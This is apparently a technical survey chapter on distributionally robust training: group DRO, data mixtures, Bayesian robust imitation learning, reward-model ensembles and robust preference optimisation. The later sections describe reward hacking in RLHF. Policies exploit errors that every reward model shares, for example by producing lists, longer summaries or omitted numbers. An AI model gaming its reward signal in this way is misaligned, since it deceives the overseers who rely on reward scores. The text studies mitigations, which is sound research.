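A large network creates another problem even if the designer cares about the training loss itself, because it can usually bring that loss close to zero on every training example. Every weighted average of these losses is then close to zero too, so the same network nearly minimises the mean, the CVaR and the worst-group loss. The finite-sample bounds are too loose to help with a network this large.

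Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem with group DRO. The designer labels each training example with a group $g$ and solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ E\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the network's parameters, $x$ is an input and $y$ its label. The maximum is also the worst expected loss over all mixtures of the groups, because no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst member. These mixtures all lie in the CVaR envelope when $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, so group DRO is never more conservative than CVaR at that level.

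Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example and look up its group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, with the step multiplied by $q_g$.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges for convex losses. The proof does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but the algorithm was stable in practice and took less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training.

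They tested it on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the network must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group is the 1,521 entailments that contain them.

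The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data. The strong penalty applies to the squared size of the parameters, and early stopping ends training before the network fits all the training data.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
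| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, all the networks reached at least 99 per cent training accuracy on every group, and group DRO clearly helped only on Waterbirds. A regularised network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits poorly. On Waterbirds with a strong regularisation penalty, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7 per cent for ordinary training and 97.5 per cent for group DRO.

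These pairs exaggerate the benefit, because strong regularisation makes ordinary training much worse on rare groups. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately and added a simple alternative that samples every group equally often.

| Data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
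| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone achieves almost nine tenths of the gain. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does slightly worse than ordinary training, and only group DRO helps. Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

For a convex loss, minimising an average of the group losses with some fixed set of weights always gives the same model as group DRO, but this can fail for neural networks, whose loss is non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two examples in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, while minimising any fixed weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.

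Small groups can still have a large gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tuned constant, accounts for this gap by making the adversary give more weight to small groups. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

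### Why the weights stop mattering

Many networks fit the training data perfectly, and robust training might still have led to a better one than ordinary training does. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why it often doesn't. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples:

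1. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input vector. The weights change the size of the multiple but not the direction.
2. The total change in the parameters is therefore always a combination of the training inputs.
3. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such change makes the model fit every example.
4. Any reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at the same model as ordinary training.

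The weights may change at every step, so this covers CVaR training and group DRO as well as fixed weights.

A small example also shows why regularisation matters. Suppose a linear model must predict labels of $+1$ or $-1$ from 100 examples. Each example has a core feature equal to half its label and a background feature equal to the label in 95 examples and to its negative in the other 5. Each example also has a feature of size 5 that no other example has, which the model can use to memorise it. Training starts with all parameters at zero. The table gives the model's output on new examples, multiplied by the true label, so a negative number is an error. The strong penalty adds 10 times the squared length of the parameter vector to the weighted squared loss.

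| Training | Background matches | Background is opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit, any weights | 0.79 | −0.27 |
| Strong penalty, equal weight on each example | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Strong penalty, equal weight on each group | 0.03 | 0.01 |

When the model fits the training data perfectly, it relies on the background and memorises the five exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new ones. The penalty discourages memorising. Equal group weights then remove most of the advantage of using the background, and the model classifies both groups correctly.

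In the 2022 paper, Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks shrinks to zero, if the weights on the training examples converge to positive values and the learning rate is small. They also show that mild regularisation doesn't help. If the regularised network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

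For classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound. In linear models, their direction still converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, however the training examples are weighted. There is no equivalent theorem for wide networks without regularisation, because they stop behaving like linear models as their parameters grow.

Zhai and colleagues list extreme width and long training as their main assumptions. Practical networks are narrower, and designers often stop training early. Since the final model depends on the examples and the starting parameters but not on how the examples are weighted, they suggest collecting or generating more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or changing the loss function.

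### Locating a failure

A designer can find out why worst-group training failed by measuring the worst group's loss on the training data and on new examples from the same groups. If the training loss is high, the optimisation failed. If only the loss on new examples is high, the network failed to generalise. If both are low and the deployed system still does badly, the designer probably chose the wrong groups.

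In one speech recognition setting in *CTC-DRO* (2025), group DRO raised the character error rate for the worst language, Cantonese, from 66.9 to 105.4 per cent. (The rate can exceed 100 per cent because extra characters count as errors.) The cause was probably failed optimisation more than overfitting on one language, because the average error rate over all languages also doubled, from 19.5 to 38.8 per cent. The paper's remedy compares languages using losses matched for length and smooths the adversary's objective, which made training more stable and reduced the error rate of the worst language.

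Evidence on generalisation depends on how much data the rare groups have. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies for several methods. Its group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI match those of Sagawa and colleagues exactly, including the margins of error, so they are probably reused. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, group DRO reaches 70.0 per cent, against 55.6 per cent for ordinary training. Simple reweighting by group reaches 72.0 per cent, and the margins of error are about 2 points. Group labels therefore help a lot here, but the worst-case objective gives no measurable improvement over simple reweighting.

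Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image classifiers under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong misleading correlation in both the training and validation sets. Methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images altered slightly to change the classifier's decision. This fits the theory, since the method changes the training examples instead of reweighting them. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to group DRO because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already learned the misleading feature, while designers typically use it from the start of training.

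They also found that the validation sets had too few minority examples for reliable tuning. With ten such examples and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Since group DRO needs well-chosen regularisation, a designer with so few examples may be unable to find a setting that works.

Group DRO also needs group labels, which can be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia detector that relied on markings specific to each hospital's X-rays. Group DRO could have addressed this problem only if somebody had noticed the markings and labelled the images. Manual labelling is often infeasible, and the automatic method Delzer and Bender tested struggled with complex features and very small groups.

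### Language models

DoReMi is the best-known use of group DRO in pretraining language models. Its groups are sources of text such as web pages, books and code. As *GEM* (2026) describes it, the method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model.
2. Train a proxy model while increasing the weights of the sources on which its loss most exceeds the reference model's loss.
3. Average the source weights over training and use them as a fixed mixture to train the final model.

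The last step is ordinary training on a fixed mixture. Language models have non-convex losses, so this might not give good worst-case performance, as in the two-example problem of Sagawa and colleagues. A worst-case guarantee for the proxy model therefore doesn't carry over to the final model.

Results for the final model's average performance are mixed. In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi lowered the log perplexity of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 3.409 to 3.358. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 25.17 to 25.62 per cent, but guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent, so this gain means little. A more relevant result is that, with a training budget of 30 billion tokens, the data's natural proportions were no longer the best mixture for any source of text, because DoReMi or another adaptive method did better on each.

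*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports less favourable results. The table compares DoReMi based on proportional and uniform mixtures with the mixture used for the OLMo language models. It shows the loss at the largest training budget on science questions, mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Mixture | ARC | MATH | MBPP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
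| DoReMi, proportional | 1.48 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| DoReMi, uniform | 1.96 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |
| OLMo | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.45 |

The choice between the two versions of DoReMi matters far more than the difference between the better version and OLMo's mixture.

In *HERMES* (2026), DoReMi did worse than a uniform mixture on 16 capability tests. The paper tentatively suggests that DoReMi gave more weight to groups such as fragments of scanned text and code templates, which had high losses but did little to improve test results. If so, the optimisation may have worked as intended, but low loss on those groups was the wrong goal. The paper leaves open whether finer groups would change the result.

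Group DRO has also produced gains in reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics problems into groups by how often the model currently solves them. In one version, an adversary gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. In the other, it leaves the weights unchanged and gives more attempts to groups where extra attempts should make the gradient less noisy, keeping the total fixed.

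The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on about 14,100 problems. Compared with uniform training, the first version raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts by a relative 9.0 to 13.1 per cent, and the second raised it by 9.2 to 10.6 per cent. These are average gains, not worst-group gains, and they may come from training more on problems the model can still learn from.

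The groups also change as the model improves, so the objective does not protect any fixed group throughout training. The loss does not measure difficulty directly, because the underlying algorithm scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem, and these scores average to zero whether the problem is easy or hard. Until the model moves away from the version that produced the answers, losses differ between groups only through a penalty for departing from the initial model. A low worst-group loss therefore does not imply a high solution rate in the hardest group. Testing for a high rate would require fixing the groups before training and reporting the solution rate in each.

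## Risk over uncertain reward functions

An agent that learns its task from people has to infer what counts as a loss, and their behaviour is usually consistent with several reward functions. If a driver demonstrates a route that never crosses grass, the grass may be dangerous, or the driver may have had no reason to cross it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from such demonstrations, and its Bayesian version assigns a probability to each candidate. Most earlier methods trained a policy for the average or most likely candidate, while others trained for the worst one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) proposes a compromise, BROIL, which applies CVaR across the candidates.

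### The objective and the linear program

Let $\ell_i$ be the negative of candidate reward function $i$, let $p_i$ be its probability, and let $L_\pi(\ell_i)$ be the expected total discounted loss of policy $\pi$ under it. BROIL solves

$$\min_\pi \ \lambda\,E\big[L_\pi(\ell)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(L_\pi(\ell)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the mean. Brown and colleagues keep the mean in the objective because an agent that attends only to unlikely bad cases can become absurdly cautious, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

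Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected loss is then $\ell_i \cdot u$, the sum of $\ell_i(s,a)\,u(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Combined with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, this gives a linear program:

$$\min_{u \ge 0,\ z \ge 0,\ b} \ \lambda\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\cdot u + (1-\lambda)\Big(b + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

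subject to

$$z_i \ge \ell_i\cdot u - b \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_a u(s',a) = d_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first constraint makes $z_i$ at least the amount by which loss $i$ exceeds the threshold $b$. The second sets the visits to each state equal to the starts there, which have probability $d_0(s')$, plus the arrivals from other states. In each state, the best policy chooses actions in proportion to $u(s,a)$.

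Solving the program for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, compared with about two hours for the method of Chow and colleagues on a similar grid. Sampling the candidate reward functions can take much longer than solving the program, since Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning solves an MDP for each sample.

### One averaged reward function

If an adversary gives candidate $i$ the probability $q_i$, then

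$$\sum_i q_i\,L_\pi(\ell_i) = L_\pi\Big(\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i\Big),$$

because the expected loss is linear in the loss function. A reweighted distribution over reward functions therefore has the same effect as a single averaged reward function. At $\lambda = 0$, BROIL minimises the worst expected loss over all averages with $q_i \le p_i/\alpha$, and this set is the same for every policy.

The guarantee also covers deployment with a single fixed reward function outside the sample, provided it is one of these averages. But it may not cover individual candidates. With 2,000 equally likely candidates and $\alpha = 0.01$, no candidate's probability can rise above 0.05, so every covered average mixes at least 20 candidates.

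The expected loss is also the same whether nature draws the reward function once per run or again at every step, unlike with transition models. Either way, the expected loss of an action in a state is its average over the candidate reward functions. This assumes that the agent does not observe its losses during the run, since it could otherwise learn which reward function holds. Only the spread of the total loss changes, as in the farmer example.

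### Three reward functions and two plans

Suppose three reward functions are equally likely. Plan A loses 0 under the first two and 15 under the third, while plan B always loses 7.

| $\alpha$ | Highest probability for one reward function | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 6.25 | 7 |
| 5/7 | 0.47 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 10 | 7 |
| 1/3 or less | 1 | 15 | 7 |

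When $\alpha$ is at least 1/3, the adversary can give the third reward function a probability of $1/(3\alpha)$, so plan A's CVaR is $5/\alpha$. The agent therefore prefers plan A only when $\alpha$ exceeds 5/7.

Suppose the true reward function is the average of the three with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Plan A then loses 6. At $\alpha = 0.8$ these weights are within the limit, and the loss is below the bound of 6.25.

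Suppose that plan A truly loses 3 and plan B loses 20, perhaps because plan B destroys something that none of the three reward functions includes. Every weighted average of the three gives plan B a loss of 7, so the true reward function lies outside their convex hull, the set of all such averages. Plan B's CVaR is 7 at every $\alpha$, so its true loss exceeds the bound by 13. More risk aversion increases the true loss here because it moves the agent from plan A to plan B. The agent prefers plan B because all three reward functions give it the same loss, but they do so only because they share the same omission.

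Which plan is better also depends on the scale of each reward function. Doubling a reward function leaves its best policy unchanged, so Brown and colleagues fix the scale by giving every sampled vector of reward weights a length of 1. In the example, doubling the third reward function changes plan A's losses to 0, 0 and 30 and plan B's to 7, 7 and 14. Plan B is then better at every $\alpha$, including $\alpha = 1$. The choice of normalisation therefore affects how much each candidate reward function counts, even if the designer makes that choice for convenience.

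### Experiments with uncertain rewards

In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a factory machine passes through four states of wear, and in each the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set $\alpha = 0.01$. The agent never replaced parts at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced them in the fourth state and sometimes in the second and third.

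Such random choices can lower CVaR. Suppose two more plans are like plan A, except that one loses 15 only under the first reward function and the other only under the second. Choosing among the three plans with equal probability has an expected loss of 5 under every reward function, which is better than plan B. But a third of the runs still lose 15, so choosing at random is better suited to a policy that runs many times than to one that runs once.

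The second experiment used a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs and one demonstration that visited only white cells. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0$, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be costly too. Brown and colleagues then replaced each loss with its difference from the demonstrator's loss under the same reward function. With this change, the agent avoided red cells completely, because crossing one would make it do worse than the demonstrator if red had a high cost. They compared policies across the posterior without fixing a true reward function, so the results measure performance under the nominal distribution. They warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

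The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the runs.
2. Score every run under every candidate reward function, and average the scores to estimate each $L_\pi(\ell_i)$.
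3. Find the threshold $b$ by trying each of these estimates.
4. Update the policy with a gradient for each candidate, weighted by $p_i\lambda$, plus $p_i(1-\lambda)/\alpha$ if its loss is at least $b$.

EPOpt cannot distinguish a bad simulator from an unlucky run because it has only one run per simulator. PG-BROIL avoids this problem without extra data because it scores the same runs under every candidate reward function.

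The fourth step gives the candidate at the threshold its full weight, even when only part of it belongs to the tail. With short lists of candidates, this may have contributed to the instability that Javed and colleagues report near $\lambda = 0$. In a navigation task with only five candidates, the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one trained at $\lambda = 0.2$.

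In that task, a robot could take a shortcut through a grey region. Entering it brought a gain of 50 with probability 0.4, a gain of 40 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.2, and losses of 40 and 500 with probability 0.05 each. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but this reading matches the paper's text.) The average gain is 5, but the CVaR of the loss from entering is positive for every $\alpha$ below 0.9. As $\lambda$ fell, the robot went from driving straight through the region to almost always avoiding it.

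Two more tasks used rewards inferred from a few human preferences between demonstrations. In one, a robot collected trash and had to stay out of a grey border. In the other, a robot arm reached for a target near a region the demonstrations never entered.

| Training | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations directly | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
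| CVaR over runs, one reward function | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Applying CVaR to outcome randomness did not help with an unknown reward function. The trash result is striking because PG-BROIL used $\lambda = 0.8$, at which every candidate reward function keeps at least 80 per cent of its probability. The mean reward function rewarded the robot about as much for staying in the white area as for collecting trash, and a small amount of risk aversion was enough to change its behaviour. However, Javed and colleagues report the result for the best value of $\lambda$ on this task, which favours their method. On the arm task, the difference in time at the target between PG-BROIL and training on the mean reward function is far smaller than the variation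 between episodes.

The arm avoided the unknown region because the designers had listed that region as a feature. The sampled weights for it ranged from $-1$ to $1$, so some candidate reward functions penalized it. If nobody had listed it, none of the candidates would have included it, and hedging across them would not have made the arm avoid it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty on its relative entropy from the initial model. If training continues too long, the predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a form of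 reward hacking.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether combining several reward models could prevent overoptimization. In place of people, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Coste and colleagues trained five smaller reward models on the same data, with different random seeds for the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five rewards for each response by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

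The first experiments used reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels were correct and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a relative-entropy penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

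Taking the minimum reward across models for each response is more cautious than applying CVaR across the models. Suppose one model assigns losses of 0 and 10 to two equally frequent responses, and another assigns 10 and 0. Each model's expected loss is 5, so the CVaR across models is 5, but the worst loss for each response is 10. In exchange, the bound covers more cases, because it holds whenever at least one model does not overestimate the reward of each response, even if that model differs between responses.

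The variance rule is not monotone, so, like the standard-deviation penalty, it can make the language model reject a response that every member rates at least as highly as the alternative. Even so, reweighting the members raises the expected loss by at most the variance penalty plus a term proportional to the chi-square distance of the new weights.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising online posts, acting as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate news summaries.

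The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data but disagreed about the responses that optimisation selected. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, so an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning misses part of the uncertainty.

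Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring of 64 summaries of a post beat a summary from the initial model. The win rate was 85.3 per cent with a single large reward model, 87.3 per cent with five models that shared the same pretraining and 90 per cent with five whose pretraining differed. The groups of five used their mean reward, which generally worked better than the minimum.

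Taking the minimum across preference-based reward models is meaningful only if the models share a zero point for each prompt. Preference training does not ensure this, because adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the rewards for each pair of responses towards a sum of zero.

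Ensembles of reward models did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely. In each case the models in the ensemble all gave higher rewards to the same change, so averaging their rewards or taking the minimum did not help.

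This is the failure of plan B. If $\ell^*$ is the true loss and $\bar\ell_q$ is any allowed average of the members, then

$$L_\pi(\ell^*) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(L_\pi(\ell)\big) + L_\pi(\ell^* - \bar\ell_q).$$

The last term is the error that remains after averaging, measured on the responses the policy produces. It may be small for the initial model and grow as training moves the policy towards responses that every ensemble member overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

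Coste and colleagues used their gold model to label the training data for their ensemble, so their results cannot reveal errors that both models make about real people's preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar when they compared two automatic evaluators. The evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a separate language model.

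Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, such as small add-on modules and averaging the parameters of several models. Members that share most of their parameters probably share more errors too, so these methods may weaken the protection that ensembles provide.

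### The relative-entropy penalty as an adversary

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its initial version can protect against shared errors. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) develops this view for relative entropy and a wider family of divergences. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the initial policy and $\tau$ the size of the penalty. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

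$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \max_d\Big\{E_\pi[d] - \tau\log E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here an adversary adds $d$ to the loss of each response and pays for changes that would also be costly under the initial policy. Its best choice is $d = \tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which raises the loss of exactly those responses that training has made more likely. Rearranging gives a bound for any error $d$ in the reward model:

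$$E_\pi[\ell + d] \le E_\pi[\ell] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\log E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{d/\tau}\big].$$

Suppose the initial policy writes lists 8 per cent of the time, training raises this to 50 per cent, and nothing else changes. If every reward model underestimates the loss of a list by 3, the true expected loss is 1.5 higher than the measured one. At $\tau = 1$ the bound allows for 1.54, so it holds and is nearly exact. At $\tau = 0.1$ it allows for 2.81. No ensemble of these reward models could give this guarantee, because they all make the same error.

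The penalty also discourages real improvements, because it applies to every change in behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that designers want the policy to move away from its initial version when they can be confident of a gain. An ensemble can avoid penalising such changes if its members agree about them, which may explain why Coste and colleagues got their best results by combining a cautious ensemble with a small penalty.

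### Robust training on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

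where $\beta$ sets the scale. Robust versions minimise the worst expected value of this loss over a set of distributions of comparisons. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with robust control, with shifted preference data in place of shifted transition probabilities. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the type of ambiguity set, not just its radius, determines which shifts it covers.

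*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows only the preference labels to change, on the grounds that developers control the prompts and responses, while human preferences contain noise that more data may not remove. The method covers a population that chooses differently between the same two responses, but not a change in the prompts.

In a simplified case, 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first response, and the set allows this share to vary from 60 to 80 per cent. The best robust model behaves as if the share were 60 per cent. If the set includes 50 per cent, the model learns no preference from that comparison.

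*TPO* (2026) jointly covers shifts in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. Its group level resembles group DRO, so it can protect a minority of annotators if the designer has identified them. The paper reports results better than or comparable to those of ordinary DPO and other robust versions across several shifts. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) instead places relative-entropy and chi-square sets over spans of tokens within responses. This protects against a change in how the parts of a response are weighted, but not directly against a change in the population of users.

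Other methods apply a risk measure to whole responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier approach that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of sampled responses. If these responses come mostly from a few difficult prompts, the bound also covers deployments where such prompts are more common. But this approach relies on a single reward model, so it gives no protection if that model is wrong.

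*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares a policy's full distribution of safety costs with that of a reference policy. Its constraint, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that the probability of exceeding any given cost be no higher than under the reference policy. If the reference policy always costs 1, a policy that costs 100 in 1 per cent of responses and nothing otherwise has the same mean cost but fails the constraint. A policy that fully meets the constraint has a CVaR no higher than the reference policy's at every $\alpha$. This guarantee covers rare bad responses, but only as measured by the given cost function. Because it is relative to the reference policy, it is weak if that policy is dangerous.

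The newest approach treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, a preference model gives the probability that people prefer the first response to the second, and each policy is trained to produce the preferred response. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average win probability with a risk measure. The general framework can apply this measure over prompts, sampled responses, annotator groups or the opponent's responses, but the main analysis applies it only over the opponent's responses.

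Suppose one response always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest, while another wins half the time against each. Both have the same average, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ the worst-case losing probability is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The worst-case probability accounts for an opponent that produces its strongest responses more often, but it does not detect disagreement between people. A response that half of the annotators always prefer and half always reject also wins half the time against every opponent response, so it looks as safe as one that everybody finds acceptable. Horwitz and colleagues use this kind of disagreement to motivate their work, but detecting it requires the annotator version.

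They also find that risk over prompts or sampled responses changes the course of training but not the solution for each prompt. Reweighting doesn't change these solutions if the model can reach the best one for every prompt separately, as with networks that fit every training example. Risk over annotators or opponents does change the solutions, because it changes the preference values the model tries to fit.

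A nonlinear risk measure might seem to require training two separate policies, since one player's risk-adjusted gain no longer equals the other's loss. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one policy playing against itself is still enough. A response's win and loss probabilities add up to 1, so translation invariance makes the two players' risk-adjusted scores for it differ only by a constant. (The paper's definition of a convex risk measure has a sign error, because no function can satisfy its monotonicity and translation conditions together, but this step needs only translation invariance.)

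Estimating the risk from small samples introduces a bias, which the paper's algorithm tracks and subtracts. In a small numerical game with 15 samples per update, this reduced the squared error from about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. For language models, the paper reports better safety results, including on types of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant drop in the preference win rate.

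*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists systematically wrong labels as one limitation of robust DPO. If nine in ten annotators in every group prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, reweighting groups, prompts or responses does not change this preference. A set of label shifts wide enough to reverse it would also include a 50 per cent split for most other comparisons, so the model would learn almost nothing from them.
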